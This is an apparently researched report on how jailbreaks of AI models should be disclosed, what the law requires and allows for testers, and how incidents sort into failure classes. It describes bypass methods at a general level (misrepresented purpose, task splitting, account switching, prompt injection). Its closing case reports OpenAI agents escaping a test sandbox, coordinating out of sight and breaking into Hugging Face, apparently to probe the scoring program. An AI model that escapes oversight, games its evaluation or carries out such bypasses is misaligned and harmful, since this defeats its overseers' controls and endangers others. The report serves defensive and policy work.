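However, anyone can use a published jailbreak that still works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives. Groups like this can copy a published technique even if they lack the skill to find a new one. Publication also cannot be undone if the fix turns out to be harder than expected.

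These arguments mostly concern different pieces of information, so they conflict less than they seem to. Customers and legislators need to know that a safeguard failed, in which product, and roughly why. They have no use for the payload, which is what an unskilled attacker most needs. Suppose two attackers a month would find a certain jailbreak on their own, and the developer, left alone, would take a year to fix it. The invented figures below show how publication could change the number of attackers.

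| What the researcher publishes | New attackers per month | Months until the fix | Total attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| Existence and failure class | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Payload | 400 | ¼ | 100 |

Publishing the payload could do less harm than silence if the developer repaired the flaw faster. With a one-day fix, about 13 attackers would get through instead of 24. But the partial release would still do the least harm, and the researcher would not have to rely on a fast repair.

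One objection to partial release is that a developer can dismiss a claim without a payload as unproven, unless a trusted tester has publicly confirmed it. A harder objection to answer is that skilled attackers can learn where to look from even a description of the failure class. This objection is stronger when the description is more specific. They would get a useful hint from "the classifier does not take earlier messages into account" but almost none from "the input filter failed".

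### A graded rule for release

The table presents this argument as a proposed rule, which no developer or standards body has adopted. The 90-day period comes from software practice and starts on the day the researcher first reports the jailbreak.

| Information | In private, at once | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: that a jailbreak works, and for what subject | The developer, and a government body if the subject is weapons that could kill many people | After the fix, or after 90 days without one |
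| Failure class | Every developer whose models may share the weakness | After all the developers known to be affected have fixed it; at 90 days, only in terms too general to guide an attack |
| Affected systems: product, version and date of the test | The same developers | Together with the existence |
| Redacted evidence, such as a screenshot without the dangerous details | The developer and an independent expert who can judge severity | After the fix, once an expert in the subject has checked that the remainder is harmless |
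| Payload | The developer, and others only if they need it to reproduce the attack, over a secure channel | Not while it or a close variant works on any available model |

The last cell allows historical examples such as "Do Anything Now", but the rule will keep most recent payloads private for a long time, because they may still work on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

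Some events should change the timetable. If criminals are already using the jailbreak, customers need to know immediately that it exists and which systems it affects, even if there is no fix. If somebody else has published the payload, keeping the failure class secret protects nobody, and other researchers can describe it without repeating or linking to the payload. If nobody at the developer has replied personally within about two weeks, the researcher should take the report to CERT/CC instead of waiting out the 90 days. A researcher who has signed an NDA may not be free to follow the public column, so it is worth reading the terms before applying. Legal risk can also limit what a researcher is willing to report.

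Barton-Cooper came close to following this rule. Ten months after his email, he and Gleave published the jailbreak's existence, the company's name and the kind of answer the jailbreak produced, but not the technique. They did not name the model version, so customers cannot tell whether the model they use was affected.

A safety engineer who receives more detail than the public should apply the same grades to internal files. The threat model that colleagues read needs to include the failure class and the affected systems. A team that needs the payload for retesting can keep it in a separate store that few people can open.

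### What the law requires developers to report

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most capable models, but not outside researchers, to report serious incidents. All three laws mainly cover harm that has already happened.

| Law | Deadline for the developer's first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
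| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that nobody has used to hurt anyone fits none of these. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. On the published facts, even the 2025 extortion campaign would probably not have met it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must also accept them from the public.

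The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might have met that test before anyone misused it. Amendments made before the act took effect brought its definitions much closer to California's, so a jailbreak that has caused no harm is now unlikely to count. Because these laws can change, developers should check the current text of all of them before relying on a deadline.

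Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires reporting of serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, is more relevant to jailbreaks than Article 73, which Longpre and colleagues cite. Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, so a jailbreak counts only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

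The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers who sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A break-in carried out with a jailbroken model could have the five-day deadline. Signatories also agree to update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. A universal jailbreak could require an update even if it caused no harm, although an updated safety report is slower and less specific than an incident report.

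Filing a report through FLARE-AI does not meet any of these obligations, because its designers built it for coordination between organisations, not legal compliance. When a jailbreak has no victim, the government therefore depends mostly on what developers volunteer. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify US officials quickly of "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", even if no one has been harmed. It set no deadline in days and decides for itself which jailbreaks are significant.

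## What the law allows a tester to reproduce

An engineer who reads about a jailbreak could rerun the technique on a system she controls or on another company's live service. She could then produce the harmful output and share it as proof. These acts carry different legal risks, and permission for one does not extend to the others.

| Act | Main legal question | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
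| Reading a disclosure | Is it lawful to possess everything in it? | The report includes illegal images as evidence |
| Rerunning the technique on one's own system | Does anyone else have rights over part of the system? | The product relies on another company's model |
| Running it on another company's live service | Has that company authorised the access? | The company has told the tester to stop, or the technique reaches stored data |
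| Producing or passing on the harmful output | Is the output unlawful whatever the purpose? | The output is an abuse image, or goes to someone who may use it |

A company that builds a chatbot on a rented model controls the chatbot but not the model, so its tests must also comply with the model developer's terms. The clearest case of testing "one's own system" is testing an open-weight model on the company's own machines. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a paper observing that independent evaluation concentrates on Meta's downloadable models because researchers can attack them locally without losing an account.

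### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Among other things, it criminalises obtaining information from a computer by accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. US states also have their own computer-crime laws.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States*, decided in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence-plate database and used it to look up a plate for money, which his department forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain the same information for police work. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either can or cannot access a computer, or a particular area within it, regardless of motive.

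A registered user of a chatbot is authorized to access the service. If she sends it a manipulative prompt and gets a forbidden answer, she seems to be misusing access she already has, much as Van Buren did. A prosecutor could reply that the model's safeguards put certain answers off limits. That is harder to argue, because the model composes the answer on request, whereas the Court had in mind areas such as files and databases.

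The argument is much stronger if the prompt makes an assistant reveal another customer's documents or the assistant's hidden instructions, because those already exist in a part of the system that the user cannot open directly. Whether the law allows a technique can therefore depend on what it retrieves.

*Van Buren* does not settle what counts as a closed gate. In a footnote quoted by Lawfare, the Court said it "need not address" whether only technological limits count or whether contracts and policies do too. Lawfare's commentator thought another footnote pointed towards authentication, such as a password check, as the deciding factor. An essay titled *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues against relying on code alone, because if a password has legal force, a letter ordering someone to stay out should too. On that view, a developer's letter ordering a tester to stay out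 could matter more than the developer's classifier.

The CFAA also allows private lawsuits, so a tester has to consider how the developer might react as well as how the government might. To sue, the developer usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the incident.

### The Justice Department's research policy

The Department of Justice's charging policy of 19 May 2022, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, directs federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant intended and carried out good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that class of device or online service, or its users, safer.

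A separate part of the policy helps people who do not meet this definition. Prosecutors may not bring an "exceeds authorized access" case merely because someone broke the terms of a public web service that anyone can join without human approval. Such a case requires that code or configuration divide the computer into areas and that the defendant entered an area entirely closed to her. An ordinary jailbreak from an ordinary account does not obviously meet those conditions.

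Whether a jailbreak reveals a "security flaw" is less clear. One that exposes a customer's password plainly does, but one that produces racist text might not. The Justice Department borrowed its definition from a 2021 recommendation by the Copyright Office, which uses similar wording in an exemption for security research. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the Copyright Office to read that exemption as covering at least some research on biased, discriminatory or infringing output. The Office declined, partly because nobody had filed the required request to expand it. The refusal does not bind prosecutors, but it leaves AI testers without an official reading to rely on.

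The policy also protects a tester less once a company has expressly withdrawn permission. If she receives and understands an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter, the Department of Justice will treat her later access as unauthorised. She could still argue that she was doing good-faith research, but she could no longer make the simpler argument that she had permission. She also cannot rely on a safeguard's failure, because under the policy a technical barrier can show that access was forbidden even if it did not work.

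The policy's rules on authorisation also don't cover the separate CFAA offence of intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command. A tester whose prompt makes a company's AI agent delete files could face that charge even if she was authorised to use the agent, although prosecutors would still have to consider whether she was doing good-faith research.

The policy is an internal instruction that the department can change and that a defendant cannot enforce in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, so a developer can sue over conduct that prosecutors would not charge.

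### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. AI systems contain software that is probably protected by copyright, so researchers worried that getting past a safeguard might break this law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

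In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security companies asked for an exemption covering "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased or harmful output. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption, which would have lasted three years, in a final rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 28 October. The Register of Copyrights had advised against it mainly because she thought the researchers did not need it.

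The Register reasoned that filters, system prompts and refusal training fall outside section 1201, which covers a measure only if a user must normally apply some information, process or treatment, such as a password, to gain access. An almost endless variety of prompts passes through these safeguards without any key. She also doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them even if they did count, because the record did not show that the system processes it differently from any other prompt. The example in the record closest to traditional circumvention was a string of seemingly random text added to a request, and she was not convinced that it qualified.

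The Register treated accounts differently. A login system is a classic access control, and a researcher who hacked it could violate section 1201. But most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission is not circumvention. She therefore concluded that opening a new account after a ban falls outside the section, though she added in a footnote that this was "not an approval of this conduct". Opening the account could still count as unauthorised access under the CFAA if the company had clearly told the person to stay away.

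NTIA agreed with most of this analysis, but it counts a jailbreak as circumvention when a researcher uses it to extract a system prompt that the model was trained to keep secret. The U.S. Copyright Office rejected this view on the record it had. Because the two disagree, a tester should treat extracting a system prompt as riskier than obtaining a forbidden answer.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the rationale for the refusal "actually good news", because the Office confirmed that common research techniques alone do not violate section 1201. The Register warned that granting an unnecessary exemption might imply that everything outside it was illegal. The good news is limited because she repeatedly confined her findings to the thin record before her, and a developer can still sue under section 1201, where the judge would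 be free to disagree with her.

Her reasoning also concerns the safeguards described to her in 2024. Some protections in use in 2026, such as programmes that give verified security professionals access to more capable models, look more like a password system than a content filter. Breaking into such a programme would be much closer to what section 1201 prohibits than rewording a prompt is.

### Usage policies and account bans

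The most likely consequence for most testers is losing an account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that probing for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, forbade users from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations and from using its output to develop competing models. Companies revise these terms often, so a tester should save the version in force on the day of the test.

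The Copyright Office's record includes two cases in which companies suspended or banned testers' accounts. Researchers studying jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, banned Reid Southen after he reported apparent plagiarism in its output. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

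A ban can do more damage to a business than to an academic. If a company's product runs on the developer's model, an engineer who tests jailbreaks through the same account could get it banned and take the product offline. She should at least use a separate account that the developer has approved.

Lawsuits are a less likely but more expensive risk. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used prompts to extract its system prompt. The claims included breach of contract and violations of the CFAA and the DMCA. The complaint contains only one side's allegations and settles no point of law, but it shows that a company may treat a rival's prompts as an attack. OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2024, arguing in court that the New York Times had "hacked" its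 products to obtain evidence for a copyright case.

### Safe harbours and whom they bind

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions. Shayne Longpre and co-authors called for one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024). They examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) adds that companies discourage outside research by implicitly threatening to ban people who reveal safety flaws.

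Longpre and his co-authors asked for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from being sued, and a technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end their research by cutting off their access.

HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, released a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. An organisation that adopts it treats good-faith research on its AI systems as authorised. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the organisation also waives conflicting terms of service to a limited extent and agrees not to sue or report the researcher. If somebody else takes legal action, the organisation will confirm on request that the research was in good faith. Its definition of good-faith research covers an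 "unintended outcome" as well as a flaw or vulnerability, which suits jailbreaks better than the Justice Department's wording does.

The promise covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, and only research reported while its programme is active. An organisation whose chatbot runs on someone else's model cannot give permission on the model developer's behalf. A company can also use HackerOne's services without adopting the statement. HackerOne's announcement, for instance, lists Anthropic as a customer but not as an adopter. So a tester has to find the promise in the target company's own programme.

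| Text | Date | Whom it binds | Whom it does not bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | 19 May 2022 | Federal prosecutors, as an internal instruction | Courts, state prosecutors, companies that sue |
| Copyright decision | 28 October 2024 | Nobody, as an interpretation of how section 1201 applies to prompts | Courts and companies that sue |
| Proposal by Longpre and co-authors | March 2024 | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it | Everyone else |
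| HackerOne's safe harbour | 20 January 2026 | Organisations that adopt it, for their own systems | Their suppliers, other companies, prosecutors |

### Child sexual abuse material

Everything discussed so far turns on permission to use a system. With some kinds of output, the developer's permission is not enough.

US federal law, in sections 2252A and 2256 of Title 18 as they stood in 2025, prohibits producing, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. The law has no general exception for AI testing. It does provide a narrow defence to a possession charge for someone who has fewer than three images, shows them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroys or reports them. This defence is meant for people who come across such material, and would be a very poor basis for a test designed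 to create it.

In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that covers realistic computer-generated images. The exception for people who need to make one to prevent, detect or investigate crime was not designed for product testing, so even developers testing their own safeguards faced legal risk.

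In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise bodies such as AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can generate this material. It would not protect an engineer who has good intentions but no authorisation. Before relying on it, she would need to confirm that the provision and its regulations are in force and cover her organisation and the planned test.

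Without such authorisation, a company can still check that its filters block the relevant requests before any image is generated, or leave the testing to a body with the necessary legal authority. Anyone who receives such an image as evidence in a jailbreak report should not forward it, even to a colleague in the security team, and should immediately ask a lawyer how to report it.

### Weapons information

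US law on weapons information depends more on intent. Section 842(p) of Title 18, enacted in 1999, makes it a crime to teach or distribute information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while intending it to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knowing the recipient intends to use it that way. A tester who obtains such an answer from her own model, shows it to nobody and reports the failure has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Her legal risk increases if she passes the answer to somebody whose purposes she has reason to suspect.

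Nuclear weapons are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats data on their design as restricted unless the government has declassified it, and the Act's definition is not limited to official documents. Disclosing such data can be a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin used the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on public sources. The government dropped the case before the appeal court ruled, so it did not settle how far the Act can restrict information from outside the government. A design generated by an AI model would raise a similar question.

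Export rules, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 in June 2026, can also restrict sending controlled technical information to foreign colleagues. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, although a person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. An unredacted jailbreak report could contain such information, which is another reason to ask for the redacted version.

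### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer to access a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access to the program or data nor has consent for access "of the kind in question" from someone who does. The Act can apply when either the tester or the target computer is in the UK, so it can cover a tester in London who attacks a service hosted in California.

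This emphasis on consent may give a company's terms more weight than they have with US federal prosecutors. A chatbot's customers clearly have consent to send prompts, but a developer could argue that this consent does not cover prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. The Act has no equivalent of the Justice Department's rule that a breach of public terms of service is not enough to bring charges. The tester could reply that she used the program in the only way possible, by typing into it. The Act does not mention AI models, and its wording supports both arguments. As in the United States, the developer's case is stronger if the prompt reaches other people's data.

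Section 3A of the Act also makes it an offence to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it to commit one of the Act's main offences. Publishing a payload that makes assistants hand over private files could meet that description. A payload that only produces offensive text is less likely to, because using it may not be an offence.

The 1990 Act as passed contains no defence for good-faith security research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, subject to safeguards. His statement does not protect a tester, who needs the company's consent unless Parliament has enacted a defence that covers her work. A defence written for software vulnerabilities might raise the same doubt about jailbreaks as the American definition does.

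### A worked example

Suppose an engineer in the United States runs a customer-service chatbot. She reads that a researcher was able to jailbreak a rival's chatbot because its filter checked each message in isolation. She wants to know whether hers has the same weakness.

A tester may read the incident report and record the failure class. She can then check her design documents, without running an attack, to find out whether her filter receives the conversation's history. If it doesn't, she already has good reason to fix it.

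If the documents do not settle the matter, she can test a separate copy of her product that holds no customer data. Instead of a dangerous request, she can use a surrogate task, which is a harmless task that the safeguard is set to block during the test. For example, she could set the filter to block questions about baking bread and see whether the technique gets a recipe past it. She should also run the test on a copy she knows is vulnerable, since otherwise a failed attack may only mean that she carried it out badly. A surrogate task works well for testing a filter but poorly for testing refusal training, because nobody has trained the model to refuse to discuss bread.

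A tester whose product runs on another company's model needs that company's permission. The surrogate task keeps the output harmless, but the technique may still trigger the company's monitoring or breach its terms. A short written agreement should name the account, the dates and the kind of test. She also needs a lawyer's advice, and probably the company's agreement, before testing refusal training with real questions about weapons.

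She would need the rival's permission to test its live service. Even if the rival has adopted HackerOne's statement, she should ask before she begins, because the statement covers only research whose results are used mainly to make the tested system or its users safer, and she wants to protect her own product. The statement also warns against reverse engineering or copying a system to create a competing product. She isn't doing that, but the rival might suspect it. The Justice Department's definition is more favorable to her because it covers research that benefits the whole class of online services that includes the rival's chatbot, but it would not stop the rival from suing.

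She should not open an account under a false name, return after a ban, or try to extract the rival's system prompt. If the rival does not answer her request, she should not treat its silence as consent. Passing the job to a colleague in London would not help, because the Computer Misuse Act also depends on consent. She should never generate abuse images or circulate weapon instructions to prove how serious the flaw is.

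Testing the rival's service would expose her to most of the legal risk in this example, and she would learn very little about her own product, because the rival may have repaired its filter since the report or may use a different model. If she finds that her own copy is vulnerable, she can fix it and tell the rival what she found without having sent any prompts to its chatbot.

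## Sorting incidents into failure classes

The engineer in the worked example could check her chatbot without her rival's prompt because she knew why the rival's filter had failed. Asking what assumption a defence relied on, and whether it was false, helps to find such a reason in other cases. The main public cases fall into six failure classes when sorted this way.

| Failure class | Assumption that failed | Defence responsible | Case |
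|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose or authority misrepresented | Users tell the truth about who they are and what the work is for | Identity and authorisation checks; refusal training | The 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude |
| Harmful goal divided into harmless-looking parts | A harmful project shows itself in at least one request | Classifiers that judge single requests; monitoring across sessions | The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude |
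| Outside content obeyed as instruction | The model treats retrieved text only as information | Separation of content from instructions; limits on outgoing channels | EchoLeak |
| Request in a form the safeguard was not trained to cover | The training examples resemble what attackers will send | Refusal training; classifiers | Amazon's finding on Claude Fable 5 |
| Boundary drawn in the wrong place | Whatever the safeguard leaves alone is harmless | The policy behind the safeguard, and its scope | Grok's sexualised images of January 2026 |
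| Detection or response too late | The company will notice and act before the harm is done | Monitoring; staff review; account bans | An attacker's use of a stolen API key for about three weeks in 2026 |

A misrepresented purpose is easy to confuse with a gap in training. The test is whether the model's answer would have been acceptable if everything the user told it had been true. If so, the model reasoned correctly from a false story, and the remedy is to check the story. Scanning a client's network for weaknesses passes this test. The ransom notes in the extortion campaign fail it because no honest security job requires them, so that campaign also belongs in another class. The Amazon finding fails too, because Anthropic meant to block that kind of work whoever asked for it. Better identity checks would therefore not have closed the gap.

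An engineer cannot tell a gap in training from a misplaced boundary without knowing whether the developer meant to block the request. More training examples may help if it did, but if its rules allowed the request, or nobody had thought about it, more examples of what the rules already forbid will not help. Outsiders often do not know what the developer intended because they have not seen the detailed policy the safeguard enforces.

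An incident can belong to several classes. In the espionage campaign, the operators lied about their purpose and split up the work, and Anthropic's monitoring caught them late. Each of these three failures needs its own fix, and a single label would leave out two of them. Because incidents can have several labels, the classes' shares can add up to more than 100%. If ten incidents have 17 labels between them, the shares of the six classes total 170%.

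### Schemes for attacks and schemes for failures

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), the best-known account of why jailbreaks work, proposes two causes, both in how developers train a model. Competing objectives arise because developers train the model to be helpful as well as safe, and a prompt can set one aim against the other. Mismatched generalisation arises because the model learns from many more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it can understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

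Mismatched generalisation is close to the fourth class in the table, which also covers the classifiers around the model. Competing objectives does not correspond to any single class. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request disguised as an educational one, which would count here as a misrepresented purpose. Neither cause covers a badly written policy or a late account ban.

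The 2025 paper refines the two causes by looking at which domains of language a model's training covered. It also calls the original account a hypothesis and says that the reasons for particular failures are still poorly understood. Someone with only a news report is therefore unlikely to be able to tell which cause was responsible. The failed assumption is often easier to identify, since the developer's description of the fix may reveal it.

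Wei and co-authors classify only the model's failures, while two widely used security schemes classify attacks. The US standards institute NIST sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of the system's life cycle. The 2025 edition of its taxonomy separates direct prompting from indirect prompt injection, which covers EchoLeak, but the extortion campaign and the Amazon finding would both come under direct prompting. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by an American non-profit, lists attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with jailbreaking as one technique among many. Both schemes include possible defences and are useful for working out what an attacker might try, but two incidents with the same entry may need quite different repairs.

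MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, also sorts attacks, grouping single-prompt jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model. Every attack goes into exactly one category, so that different testers label it the same way. This rule makes sense for a benchmark, whose designers can write each prompt to represent one mechanism, but it would suit incidents badly because an incident usually involves several failed defences.

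An incident's failure class depends on the target, because the same disguised request might expose a gap in one company's classifier and a misplaced boundary in another's policy. MLCommons criticises schemes that group attacks by their outcome, and its criticism partly applies here. Dependence on the target would be a serious defect in a scheme for comparing the robustness of models, but an engineer needs it to identify what to repair.

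### The AI Incident Database

The largest effort to sort real cases is built around the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that volunteers help to compile. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the database separates incidents, which involve alleged harm or near-harm, from issues, where the harm is only potential or anticipated. A jailbreak that a researcher demonstrates and reports may therefore be classed as an issue, and a search of incidents alone would miss it.

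The database hosts several taxonomies. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts cases by harm, such as injury or financial loss. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes another, which classifies goals, methods and failures (GMF): what a system was for, what technology it used and what technical faults led to the harm. The failure causes in GMF are faults in the AI system itself, such as biased training data, so it does not record which safeguard should have stopped an attacker.

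GMF's most useful idea for jailbreaks is its confidence label. Annotators mark each classification "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they have above-average confidence. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that this distinction matters when the only evidence is an incomplete report by a third party. In a first batch of 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential". The annotators gave each incident an average of 1.2 goals but 3.8 failure causes, because news reports usually make a system's purpose obvious but leave annotators to guess why it failed.

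Annotators' guesses can also inflate the count of a fault. When a report lacks technical detail, Pittaras and McGregor have annotators look at earlier incidents involving similar systems. If annotators know that one fault caused three translation errors, they will tend to list it as a potential cause of the next seven, even when the press gave no technical details about them. The database then shows ten cases of the fault, although only three provide any evidence for it. Anyone who uses the labels as failure classes should count known and potential causes separately.

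*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database. It does not treat having several as a problem, because classifying causes and classifying harms serve different purposes. It treats categories that go out of date as a bigger problem. A scheme based on technology from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Classes based on failed assumptions should last longer, since people will go on lying about their purposes whatever the technology. But the six classes come from a small number of cases and may well be incomplete.

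### Four incidents that may not be jailbreaks

News reports use "jailbreak" loosely, and people also do harm with AI models without bypassing a safeguard. Analysts can sort such cases by asking whether a safeguard existed, whether it applied to the request, and whether the user defeated it. The last column of the table uses GMF's confidence labels.

| Incident | Did a safeguard exist? | Did it apply? | Was it defeated? | Failure class |
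|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas vehicle explosion, January 2025 | Yes | Only as warnings, by OpenAI's account | No sign of it | None established |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Yes, for some content | Apparently not to these edits | No | Misplaced boundary (potential) |
| Boko Haram's use of chatbots, reported July 2026 | Yes | To some requests | Yes, according to former members | Misrepresented purpose (potential) |
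| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes, isolation of the agents | Yes | Yes, but by the agents themselves | Late detection (known); the escape fits no class well |

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI said the model gave him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, adds that the same questions still worked a week later and that the information did not appear to be restricted.

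This seems to be misuse without a jailbreak. OpenAI could have drawn a stricter boundary, but that would have obstructed people buying fireworks legally and denied him little that a search engine couldn't supply. The public evidence is also incomplete. Two days after the police briefing, Fortune (2025) noted that people had some idea of what he asked but not of what ChatGPT answered. The case is a valid reference event for how an attacker might use a chatbot in planning, but it should not be counted as a defeated safeguard.

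**Grok.** Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the non-profit AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images and judged that 2% showed people aged 18 or younger. The ages are approximate because a Google model estimated them.

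The users' plain requests worked without any trick. xAI lists filters and safety training among its safeguards, but they evidently did not stop these edits. X's later statement supports this reading. Storey reports in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* that the company said in mid-January it had introduced technical measures to prevent such edits through the Grok account. The label is only "potential" because xAI has not explained whether it allowed these edits on purpose, overlooked them, or built a filter that did not work. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation in January and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026).

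An engineer should keep separate records for the periods before and after the January changes, because the new restrictions affect how a later incident should be classified. X said it would block images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal. Storey points out that a user might get round this with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. That would defeat a safeguard, but it would not be a jailbreak, because the user would be disguising a location instead of manipulating the model with a prompt. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit material still on the platform. Hosting old images is a failure to remove them and does not show that anyone had got past the new measures.

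In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a study of how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she interviewed 27 former members, who described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Foreign operatives trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and the training covered jailbreaking. The chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons or attacks, and trained users then worked around the refusals or asked their trainers for help. If a company blocked an account, they switched to another.

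Of the four cases, this one best fits the definition of a jailbreak. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that former members said they often disguised requests as legitimate projects, which points to a misrepresented purpose. Changing accounts belongs in the same class, since a banned user who returns under another name is lying about who he is. But some of the requests needed no jailbreak. After a trench stopped an assault on a military base, commanders asked how to make motorcycles jump over one. A stunt rider might ask the same question, so a safeguard that refused it would be a poor one.

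The labels remain "potential" because the evidence is what people remembered, sometimes years later. The published accounts do not link a particular bypass to a model version, a date or a layer of defence. Juelich did not test whether the methods work against the latest safeguards or measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. Her study is good evidence that organised groups keep trying after a refusal, but weaker evidence about how any one company's defences failed.

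Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

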